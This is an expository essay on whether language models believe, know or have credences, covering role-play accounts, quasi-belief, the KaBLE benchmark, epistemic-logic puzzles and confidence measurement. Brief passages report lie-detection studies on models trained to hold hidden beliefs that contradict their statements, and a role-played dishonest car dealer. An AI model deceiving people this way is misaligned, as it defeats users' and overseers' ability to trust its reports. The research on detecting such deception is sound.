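An agent that releases software after reading a log of passed tests acts much like a person who believes the tests passed. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this likeness is misleading, because a system trained on people's writing can sound and act as if it has beliefs without having any. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that we should keep in mind how these systems work before we say that they know or believe things.

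### Predicting words and knowing facts

Shanahan separates the language model itself, which he calls the bare-bones model, from the systems that developers build around it. The bare-bones model only computes which tokens are likely to come next. If we give it "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, we have asked which words are likely to follow these in the vast body of text that people have written, not who first walked on the Moon. The model also continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Its task is the same in all three cases, even though the answer about Armstrong is true of the real world, the one about Frodo is true only in Tolkien's novels, and "little star" is just part of a rhyme.

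Suppose a model gives "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Even if we say the model knows which word is likely to come next, Shanahan argues that this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that confusing the two is a category mistake. A model could also know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but nobody can know *that* twinkle twinkle little. K_a p makes sense only if p is a proposition, and "twinkle twinkle little" isn't one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues similarly that, because developers train models at every stage to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs that models have would be about statistical correlations between tokens.

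Shanahan accepts that a language model contains information about Rwanda, but so does an encyclopedia, and we don't literally think an encyclopedia believes anything. The bare-bones model has no way to check its words against the world, whereas a person who is unsure which country is south of Rwanda can look at a map or ask a friend. According to Shanahan, only something that can update its beliefs in light of evidence from the world we share can have beliefs about that world.

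This argument about checking is more convincing than the argument about prediction, but it applies to fewer systems. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he never meant to rule out beliefs in all systems built on language models. He thinks it becomes more appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats as developers add abilities. A simple chatbot cannot see whether a particular pot is full of water. The word fits better for a system that can look at images, retrieve web pages or run code, and better still for one that controls a robot. An agent that can rerun the tests, and withdraw its claim if they fail, can check what its claim is about. Shanahan's doubts therefore carry less weight for such an agent than for a chatbot, although he also stresses that people learn language by living among other speakers, which the agent has not done.

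### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. Before a conversation starts, the software gives the model a hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and often includes sample dialogue. The model then continues the conversation as such an assistant plausibly would. We can talk about what the character believes, much as we talk about what Hamlet believes, without supposing that the model believes it too.

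A language model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, with no access to newer information, may tell a user that France, who won in 2018, are the champions. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken. Shanahan and his co-authors prefer to say that the model is playing a character who tries to tell the truth, and who believes that France are champions because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed it.

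The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor usually settles on a part in advance. In 20 questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object need not choose one. It can generate answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time. In an ordinary game, each answer rules out some of the guesser's possible worlds, and the guesser can discover the object chosen in the actual world. With a chatbot, there may be no fact about which object it has in mind, so nobody can know it. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid this by writing down an object in text hidden from the user. They think a chatbot treats its character like the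 object in the game, keeping many possibilities open and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

Their account still lets us distinguish kinds of false statement by asking the same question many times. A model that is making things up gives answers with very different meanings, while one playing a sincere but misinformed character keeps giving much the same answer. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with any one buyer, but it will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

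The role-play account casts doubt on a model's statements such as "I believe the tests passed" and "I am 90% sure". People with beliefs and doubts wrote sentences like these in the training text, so a model that imitates the text will write them too. For this reason, Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set aside models' own reports when they ask whether models have credences. If a model is equally likely to write "I am 90% sure" whether or not it has a credence, the sentence is not evidence either way. But learning a sentence by imitation doesn't show that a model has no credence, since people also learn from others how to express their beliefs.

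### Training objectives and the means of meeting them

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that people who make the argument from prediction confuse a goal with the means of achieving it. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because they help her make a profit. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a language model predict text. For example, "83 × 97 =" is usually followed by "8,051", and a network that can multiply will predict the answers to unfamiliar multiplication problems better than one that has only memorised familiar ones.

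Levinstein and Herrmann compare training to natural selection, which rewards survival and reproduction but often favours creatures with accurate beliefs. They don't claim that training must produce beliefs. Researchers have described situations in which creatures do better with inaccurate beliefs, or without learning from their environment. Whether training a language model rewards truth enough to produce beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question.

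Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does, and overlook the later training that rewards models for more than predicting text. Shanahan had anticipated the point about later training with the example of a controversial politician, Boris Frump, who receives equal praise and insult in the original training text. If human raters reward neutral answers, the model will call him "a well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, the model is still predicting likely words, but the likely words are now those that raters would approve of. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain how the model finds those words. If raters approve of true answers, keeping track of the truth is again a useful way to find them.

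Levinstein and Herrmann also reject Shanahan's claim that anything with beliefs must be able to update them. Even if he is right, they argue, language models can update in two ways. Training changes their weights, and new text in the context changes their answers for as long as it stays there. An agent that reads a log of failed tests and stops saying that the tests passed has updated in the second way. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open another of Shanahan's worries, that a network might track something that correlates with truth without having a model of the world. In that case, its internal states might not be the kind of thing that can be true or false.

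The reply only partly answers the role-play account, which allows the network to be sensitive to truth. A model needs accurate information to play a knowledgeable assistant well. But the training text also includes writing by conspiracy theorists, and to predict it, a model needs to represent what they think. Let p be "people have walked on the Moon", a the assistant and c the conspiracy theorist. To predict both characters well, a model needs to represent B_a p and B_c ¬p. The usefulness of truth for prediction doesn't establish whether the model, m, also has its own belief that p, B_m p.

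Probes might help answer this if they could separate what the model represents as true from what its character believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses they collected from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. Many of the probes failed to pick out the false answers, especially when comparing correct and incorrect answers given by the same character. The models may represent their characters' beliefs in place of the facts, or the probes may have learned to detect something other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest training probes on data in which truth is not correlated with such other properties.

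The role-play account is also weaker for the models that most people use. Shanahan and his co-authors apply it mainly to models that have had only the first phase of training, and say it is unclear whether the account remains valid after later training. If that training makes a model play the same assistant in nearly every conversation, "the assistant believes p" and "the model believes p" will lead us to expect nearly the same behaviour. The distinction matters even less once an agent can act. Shanahan (2024) observes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that an agent playing an assistant who sends emails and buys things sends real emails and buys real things, so playing the part differs little from doing the job.

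### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Researchers often write that a model is, for example, 75% confident that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such statements literally, as descriptions of the model's credences. The statements look like descriptions of facts, and researchers support them with measurements, which suggests that they think there is something to measure. Keeling and Street also argue against two non-literal readings.

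On one reading, the statement that a model is confident in a proposition is shorthand for a token probability. This would make sense if researchers ascribed confidence only in propositions about the next token. But they also ascribe confidence in propositions about films, history and science, and we can't translate "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" into a claim about the next token.

On the other reading, researchers only mean that they can get a useful number out of the model. A company that wants to warn users about doubtful answers needs calibrated numbers, whether or not they express credences. But many researchers who develop these measurements say they want models to be honest about their own internal states. Some also warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which would not concern them if they only wanted calibrated numbers.

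The argument is convincing for the researchers Keeling and Street quote, and Keeling and Street accept that others may speak less literally. Smolin and Wilder ask whether ascribing beliefs to models helps predict their answers, and leave open whether this is what having a belief consists in. A statement can also be meant literally and still be false. Chemists once said, and meant literally, that burning wood released phlogiston, but there was no such substance. If models have no credences, every literal statement about how confident a model is will be mistaken in the same way.

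### Credences as mental states or as constructs from choices

Whether models have credences depends on what credences are. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real mental state that, together with what the agent values, causes its choices. Behaviourists hold that a credence is a number constructed from the choices themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known construction. He treated each option f as assigning an outcome f(s) to every possible state of the world s. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when

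Σ_s P(s) u(f(s)) > Σ_s P(s) u(g(s)).

One of these axioms is that an agent that prefers f to g, and g to h, also prefers f to h. Another implies that if an agent would prefer f to g after learning that the tests passed, and also after learning that they failed, it prefers f to g before it learns the result.

Suppose an agent wants a prize and must choose whether to receive it if the tests passed or if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls is red. If the agent chooses the tests when 94 of the balls are red but the urn when 96 are red, its credence that the tests passed is between 0.94 and 0.96, however much it values the prize. A behaviourist thinks that having this credence consists in making a full set of choices like this. A mentalist thinks the choices are only evidence of the credence, because a program could make the same choices by looking them up in a table.

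Keeling and Street argue that researchers who ascribe credences to models are mentalists. These researchers cite the confidence a model states, how often it repeats an answer, or its token probabilities, whereas behaviourists would cite consistent patterns of choice. The researchers also say that confidence gives insight into how a model processes information, and a number constructed from choices would play no part in that processing. They mean the same kind of state that people have. One group, for example, compares two models with two students who choose the same exam answer but differ in how sure they are.

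A network of computer chips and a brain can have the same kind of mental state only if different physical systems can realise that state. Functionalists think they can, because they define a mental state by the role it plays in a system. Keeling and Street note that we can be functionalists about credences without being functionalists about conscious experience, so a model could have a credence of 0.9 without feeling anything.

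### Whether credences best explain what models can do

Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences in the mentalist sense, but the evidence is inconclusive. The most promising argument is an inference to the best explanation. Models can find their way around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout. If degrees of confidence about the layout best explain this ability, we have reason to think that models have them. Philosophers of science argue in a similar way that electrons exist, because the success of theories about them would otherwise be very surprising.

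Keeling and Street accept that credences could explain the ability, but doubt anyone has shown that they explain it best. Statistical patterns in language might be enough to explain it. Evidence that a probe can detect from a model's activations whether a sentence is true makes it more plausible that the model has beliefs. But the activations might represent some other attitude, such as a desire whose strength happens to correlate with truth. Even if they represent belief, the belief might not come in degrees, as a credence does.

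They seem unlikely to represent desires, and researchers could test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's claims or its goals change. The question about degrees is harder. Smolin and Wilder's relevant finding is that a single inferred degree of belief predicts a strong model's answers. They used 500 cases in each of three settings. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, they inferred a number between 0 and 1 from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Inferring two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

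We would expect this if a model had a credence about each case and used it in all its answers. But researchers infer the number from the model's outputs, so it fits the behaviourist's idea of a credence more directly than the mentalist's. The model might instead use separate procedures for different questions that all respond to the same facts about the patient. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look for an internal quantity that matches the inferred number, and then change it. If the model's probability estimates, decisions and bets all shifted together as predicted, a single credence would be the better explanation.

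Current probes may not be reliable enough to show what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested methods of detecting lies on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that conflicted with what they said, using the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Methods that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models simply told to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

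Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs to chatbots without examining their internal workings. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that starts from the observation that chatbots answer questions. Answering makes sense as an action only if the answerer has beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answers questions, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs. Shanahan's examples show why this inference needs more support. We also say that a phone "thinks" we are in the car park, without concluding that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever can reply that we speak literally about chatbots but not about phones, but that is part of what the sceptics dispute.

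### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to discuss what models believe without settling this dispute. He defines a system as having a quasi-belief that p if we can use an appropriate method to interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists accept this condition as a definition of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new term. A quasi-belief may therefore also be a real belief, and people have quasi-beliefs too. The definition of quasi-belief leaves out more than that of Schwitzgebel's belief*, which omits consciousness but keeps a specific list of dispositions.

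Quasi-beliefs can explain behaviour much as beliefs do. If an agent quasi-desires to release the software once the tests pass, and quasi-believes that they have passed, we can expect it to release the software. Models are inconsistent on some subjects, but Chalmers thinks they are consistent enough on others to have many quasi-beliefs.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term covers too much. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, turned users' statements into questions, so we could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in kind, and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's belief is real. But someone who wants to know more about us normally uses the answers. ELIZA did very little with them, so a careful interpreter would ascribe few quasi-desires to it.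 This reply, however, makes the difference one of degree, which Congdon doubts.

The definition also doesn't tell us which system has the quasi-belief. Suppose a user asks a model to play a conspiracy theorist for a whole conversation. If we interpret only that conversation, we will say the system quasi-believes that the Moon landings were faked, but if we include the model's other conversations, we will say it quasi-believes they were real. Chalmers ascribes quasi-beliefs to an entity tied to a single conversation and its memory, so he can give the first answer and still accept that other conversations with the same model involve different quasi-beliefs. Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing a model from its individual running copies. They let a model reason about a case, started several continuations from the same point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each.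 The inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so one copy's beliefs can differ from those we would ascribe to the model in general.

A quasi-belief may be enough for someone who only needs to predict whether an agent will release the software, but the researchers Keeling and Street describe need more, because they want a model to be honest about its internal state. A model that perfectly imitated a calibrated person would have a quasi-credence of 0.9 whenever that person would be 90% sure, and we would still not know whether "I am 90% sure" described anything inside the model.

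## Whether models respect the difference between knowing and believing

People can believe something false, but they cannot know it, which makes "know" a factive verb. If a model does not treat "know" as factive, we cannot translate its "I know" as the knowledge operator K, even if we have good reasons to say that it has beliefs.

### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a set of questions that tests whether models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. They started from 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half were facts checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and they made the other half false by changing a detail. They put each sentence into 13 templates, which gave 13,000 questions with the answer options "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The table shows the main kinds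 of question, with p standing for the sentence.

| What the question tests | Template | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Is it true that p? | "Yes" if p is true, otherwise "no" or "undeterminable" |
| The user's belief | I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | "Yes", whether or not p is true |
| Someone else's belief | James believes that p. Does James believe that p? | "Yes", whether or not p is true |
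| Knowledge and truth | I know that p. Is it true that p? | "Yes" if p is true; no fixed answer if p is false |
| Knowledge about knowledge | James knows that Mary knows that p. Does James know that p? | "Yes" or "undeterminable" if p is true; no fixed answer if p is false |

The version published in November 2025 covers 24 models. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports the most striking results, which concern the user's beliefs. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Neither the question nor the correct answer depends on whether the belief is true.

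These results are about belief, and KaBLE provides less evidence about factivity. If p is true, a model that answers "yes" to "I know that p. Is it true that p?" may have inferred p from K_a p or recognised p as a fact. If p is false, the user's statement cannot be true, and the benchmark does not specify a correct answer. The evidence on factivity therefore comes mostly from the models' explanations. According to Dolan, models rarely pointed out that nobody can know something false. They usually checked p or rejected it without mentioning the word "know". On questions about James and Mary, they sometimes relied on the principle that knowledge implies truth and sometimes treated what the two knew as irrelevant.

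This is weak evidence that the models lack the principle. A model can reply "that is false" to a user who claims to know p without violating factivity, because if p is false, the user doesn't know p. A model would violate factivity if it accepted both that the user knows p and that p is false.

The question about what James knows also has a logical answer. Because p follows from "Mary knows that p", a logically omniscient James who knows that Mary knows p also knows p. KaBLE accepts "undeterminable" here as well, which is reasonable if James might not have drawn that conclusion.

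### Correcting the user instead of answering

A model might get these questions wrong because it confuses what someone believes with what is true, or because it assumes the user wants something other than an answer. James Zou, the senior author of the KaBLE study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth, rather than answering "10%".

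Outside experts disagree about how to interpret such replies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré says the models check facts too early, and he wants them to register what the user believes before verifying it. Pablo Haya Coll sees a structural weakness in the models' ability to separate conviction from truth.

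The results on other people's beliefs favour Carrasco-Farré's interpretation. The newer models in the study correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief 95% of the time when that person was James or Mary, but only 62.6% of the time when it was the user. In logic, B_James p and B_user p differ only in the name of the agent, so a model that confused belief with truth should fail on both. In conversation the cases differ because a user who has just stated a falsehood may benefit from a correction, while James is not there to hear one. "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" is also a strange thing to ask, and a listener might reasonably suppose that the speaker wants to know whether p is true.

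Older models had more trouble than later ones with other people's false beliefs. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that when a third-person belief was false, accuracy fell by 15.5% in models released before GPT-4o and by 1.6% in later ones. When the false belief was the user's own, the drop was similar, at 38.6% in the older models and 34.3% in the later ones.

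Small changes in wording also affect accuracy. When the question was "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, even though the benchmark accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable" for this question. Dolan's article treats such drops as a sign of superficial pattern matching. But "really" also changes what the question suggests, since people often ask whether they really believe something when they are having second thoughts.

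Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 study, but the problem remains. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) put the question about the user's belief to 10 models with downloadable weights, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. With the verb "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. In each case, the models tended to confirm the user's attitude when it fitted the facts.

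To find out why, Nguyen and Salim classified the models' written reasoning. In 42.9% of the responses they sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, such responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. The researchers then added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. For "believe" and three similar expressions, this changed average accuracy on false claims as follows:

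| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

A single instruction removed well over half of the errors, so the models could usually tell what the user believed. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the user asks whether he believes p and the model answers whether p is true. This is mainly a conversational failure, but excessive helpfulness doesn't fully explain it. A person can check a claim, find it false and still report correctly who believes it. The models did worse when told to check, which suggests that they gave the result of the check instead of answering the original question. Even when the prompt forbade checking, about a fifth of the answers were wrong. The researchers did not test closed frontier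 models, so we do not know how far those share the problem.

In one of their tests, when a user claimed to be anywhere from 0% to 80% confident of something false, the five largest models confirmed that the user had that level of confidence at least 73% of the time. When the user claimed 100% confidence, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18% to 48%, while accuracy on true claims barely changed. The models may treat complete confidence like knowledge, which requires the claim to be true, although in ordinary English people can be completely confident and wrong.

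### How an announcement changes what agents know

KaBLE's questions describe a fixed situation, but much of what agents know about each other comes from what they tell each other. Dynamic epistemic logic extends the logic of knowledge to cover such changes. Its simplest case is a public announcement, which is true and which everyone hears, knows that everyone else hears, and so on. To work out the effect of announcing φ:

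1. Evaluate φ in every world of the Kripke model.
2. Delete the worlds where φ is false, along with all arrows to and from them.
3. Evaluate what each agent knows in the worlds that remain.

The formula [φ!]ψ means that if φ is true, then ψ is true after someone announces φ. In the two-world model of the test log, announcing p ("the tests passed") deletes v, the world where they failed. Only w remains, so p becomes common knowledge. It could not become common knowledge through messages sent over an unreliable channel.

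Announcing a truth does not always make it known. For example, A might truthfully announce to B, "The tests passed, and you do not know it", which is p ∧ ¬K_B p in symbols.

| Formula | In w, before | In v, before | In w, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | true |
| K_B p | false | false | true |
| p ∧ ¬K_B p | true | false | false |

The sentence is true in w and false in v, so the announcement deletes v. B then knows that the tests passed, which makes the second half of the sentence false, so A could not truthfully repeat it even though it was true when A said it. If B's software copied the sentence into its memory file as a lasting fact, the file would contain a falsehood.

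B cannot come to know this sentence in any other way either. If B knew it, B would know both p and that B does not know p. Knowledge is factive, so it would follow that B does not know p, which is a contradiction. A can know the sentence without contradiction, and does in the original model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

Logicians often illustrate repeated announcements with the puzzle of the muddy children. Two children can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Child 1 is muddy and child 0 is clean. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which deletes the world where both are clean from the four possible worlds. Child 1 sees a clean forehead, so she knows that she is muddy, and says so. Until then, child 0 considered it possible that both were muddy. In that world, child 1 would have seen a muddy forehead and could not have known about her own. Her statement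 deletes that world, so child 0 now knows that he is clean.

A language model may solve this puzzle by reasoning about possible worlds or by recalling a solution it has seen many times. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to tell these apart by changing the story and the logical structure independently. They used three well-known stories, about muddy children, wise men with coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes, and wrote four new ones. In one of the new stories, a coach tells each gymnast which of the others reached the final, then announces that at least a certain number did.

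In half of the 1,400 puzzles, each of the ten characters knows the status of everyone else, as in the classic version. A short formula then gives the answer. If the father announces that at least q children are muddy, and k actually are, the muddy ones first know their own status in round k − q + 1, and the clean ones one round later. In the other half, each character sees only a random selection of the others, and no such formula exists. The solver has to list the worlds that fit the announcement, work out who would know their own status in each, delete the worlds that don't match the answers given, and repeat.

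The model played one of the characters. The researchers asked for its status only in the first round when it could work out the answer, so "I don't know" was never correct. The table gives the models' macro-F1 scores, which combine performance on puzzles where the answer is "yes" and puzzles where it is "no". A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Classic story, full view | New story, full view | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
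|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story made almost no difference to the models' results when the characters could see everyone else, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the text of the puzzles. Their results depended much more on who could see whom. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognised a familiar type of problem and applied its known solution, and that they have limited ability to reason from the possible worlds. When characters could not see everyone else, GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the classic ones, perhaps because a classic story prompted a solution that no longer worked.

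The puzzles with partial views are also harder, so the drop alone does not prove that the models relied on a pattern. But the puzzles are still manageable. With ten characters and an announcement that at least eight have the property, only 56 worlds remain at the start. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.38 on these puzzles, more than either GPT-5-nano result and more than GPT-5 achieved on the classic stories. The most likely explanation is that these models often answered "I don't know" when they could have found the answer by elimination.

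The study also excluded five models that scored close to chance on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 46%. These scores may understate what the models can do, because the prompt required the answer on the first line and the explanation after it. That order puts a model at a disadvantage unless it reasons before it starts to write. Agents that can run code could instead write a short program to carry out the elimination procedure.

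### Checking each step of belief tracking

Logic can also help models reason about beliefs. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and often test it with stories in which someone moves an object. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses one in which John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the kitchen, and Mary then moves it to the table. A public announcement cannot represent Mary's action, because John does not notice it.

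Dynamic epistemic logic handles this by giving events the same structure as worlds. Before Mary acts, the model needs only one world, d, where the chocolate is in the drawer. There are two possible events: m, in which Mary moves the chocolate, and n, in which nothing happens. The actual event is m. Mary knows this, but John believes that n occurred.

An operation called the product update then combines each world with each event that could happen in it. This produces two new worlds, (d, m) with the chocolate on the table and (d, n) with the chocolate in the drawer. An agent considers a new world possible if it considered both the old world and the event possible. In (d, m), the actual world, Mary considers only (d, m) possible and John considers only (d, n) possible. Mary therefore believes that the chocolate is on the table and that John believes it is in the drawer.

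Wu and colleagues wrote a program that performs these updates sentence by sentence. They generated 20,000 stories with questions, had GPT-4o-mini reason through them, and used the program to mark each step as right or wrong. They used these labels to train a checker, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to score individual steps. A small language model then answers a new question up to 1,024 times, and the system chooses the answer whose lines of reasoning have the highest total score.

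This raised average accuracy from 47.4% to 81.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 75.1% to 84.5% for Qwen3-4B. On the most deeply nested questions, about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 36.8% to 75.0%. Choosing the most common answer without the checker did not help, so repeated attempts alone do not explain the gain.

The figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they use the best of four ways of combining the step scores and the test stories came from the same generator as the training stories. The checker is also larger than the models it helped. A second set of stories, written by people, is a better test of whether the method generalises. On that set, Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4%, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, got slightly worse on the stories in which a character has a false belief.

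Each update replaces one model of the situation with another, so an agent that needs to know what someone used to believe must keep the old one. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested this with conversations in which a speaker changes his mind. For example, a customer thinks a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager tells him it needs 24 hours' notice. Six language models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, could usually identify what the speaker believed after the change, but were much worse at identifying what he had believed before.

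### Other people's beliefs and a model's own

In the false-belief tests reported in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 outscored people by about 25 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 20 points below people. Models also respond to the choice of verb. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 models with downloadable weights, found that the non-factive verb "thinks" makes both models and people more likely to attribute a false belief.

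Success on such tasks shows that a model can work out B_John p from a story and keep it separate from p, which is part of using the word "believe" correctly. This success does not show that the model itself believes anything. For example, the program that Wu and colleagues wrote tracks nested beliefs by exact rules, but nobody would say that it has beliefs of its own.

The failures on KaBLE are in one way better evidence about a model's own beliefs. When DeepSeek R1 refused to confirm that a user believed a false proposition p, its information about the facts affected its answer to a question that didn't depend on them. Dispositionalists would expect an agent that believes ¬p, among other things, to persistently reject p even when asked about something else.

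*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao et al., 2026) examines the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence can be true although nobody can sensibly assert it. Its form, p ∧ ¬B_a p, resembles A's announcement to B, except that the speaker is talking about himself. In the standard logic of belief, no agent can believe it. Someone who did would believe p, and so by positive introspection would believe that he believed p, while also believing that he did not.

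The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether it made sense for a character named Robin to say sentences of this kind. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Their answers also depended on what Robin was doing. When the models reasoned first, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points if Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding a comment. The same change raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points.

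The models did not seem to reach these judgements by working out what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately what state a speaker might be in after saying a given sentence. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. If Robin had evidence of rain but believed it was dry, she could assert only that it was not raining, according to the first set. According to the second, she could have said the paradoxical sentence in that same state. The written reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases, which suggests that they applied a rule they had learned about the paradox.

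A model could therefore judge other speakers' sentences correctly without following the same rule when it speaks for itself. Researchers could test this more directly for "know" by waiting until an agent says "I know that the tests passed", showing it a reliable log of failures, and asking whether it had known that they passed. An agent that respects factivity should answer that it had claimed to know this, and perhaps believed it, but had not known it. If it answers "I knew that they passed, but they failed", it is not using "know" in the sense of K.

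## Whether reports, repeated answers and token probabilities measure a degree of belief

If an agent's "I am 90% sure" describes the agent accurately, the agent has a credence of 0.9. To check this, researchers need a way to measure the credence. They have three standard methods, which Keeling and Street illustrate with the proposition that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*:

- Ask for a number. If the model answers "75%" when asked how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, researchers take its credence to be 0.75.
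- Ask many times and count. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 separate answers to "Who directed Fight Club?", they take its credence to be about 0.95. If it names him in 40, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they take it to be about 0.40.
- Read a token probability. They ask whether the statement is true or false, and take the probability that the next token is "True" as the credence.

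Researchers often use a model's confidence reports, repeated answers and token probabilities interchangeably. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses all three as proxies for what a model believes. Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, these methods may not track them. If they don't, most statements about how confident a model is would be false.

### One report among several

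A model's report of its confidence is a sample. In the first section's example, at a temperature of 1, the model wrote "90% sure" in half of its runs, "95% sure" in 40% and "80% sure" in 10%. Its weights and input were the same in every run, so its credence presumably was too. At most one of the three numbers can equal that credence, so the model misreports it in at least half of its runs.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking the same question repeatedly. Keeling and Street suggest that if nearly all of 100 reports lie between 93% and 97%, we could plausibly infer a credence of around 0.95. A person's reports probably vary in a similar way. Sampling therefore makes a single report imprecise but not worthless. In the earlier example, the reports average 91%, and none is more than 11 points from that average.

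Averaging does not help if the reports are all wrong in the same direction, or if they depend on how researchers ask. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats. These were a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If all three formats expressed the same credence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The rank correlations were only 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

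The correlations are low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, so they varied little. But the models also passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a number that high. An agent with credence c expects c − 2(1 − c) points from answering, which is positive whenever c is above 2/3. At a credence of 0.9 it expects 0.7 points, so it should answer. When a model passed on one of these questions, either the number was not its credence or it was not choosing the option with the higher expected score.

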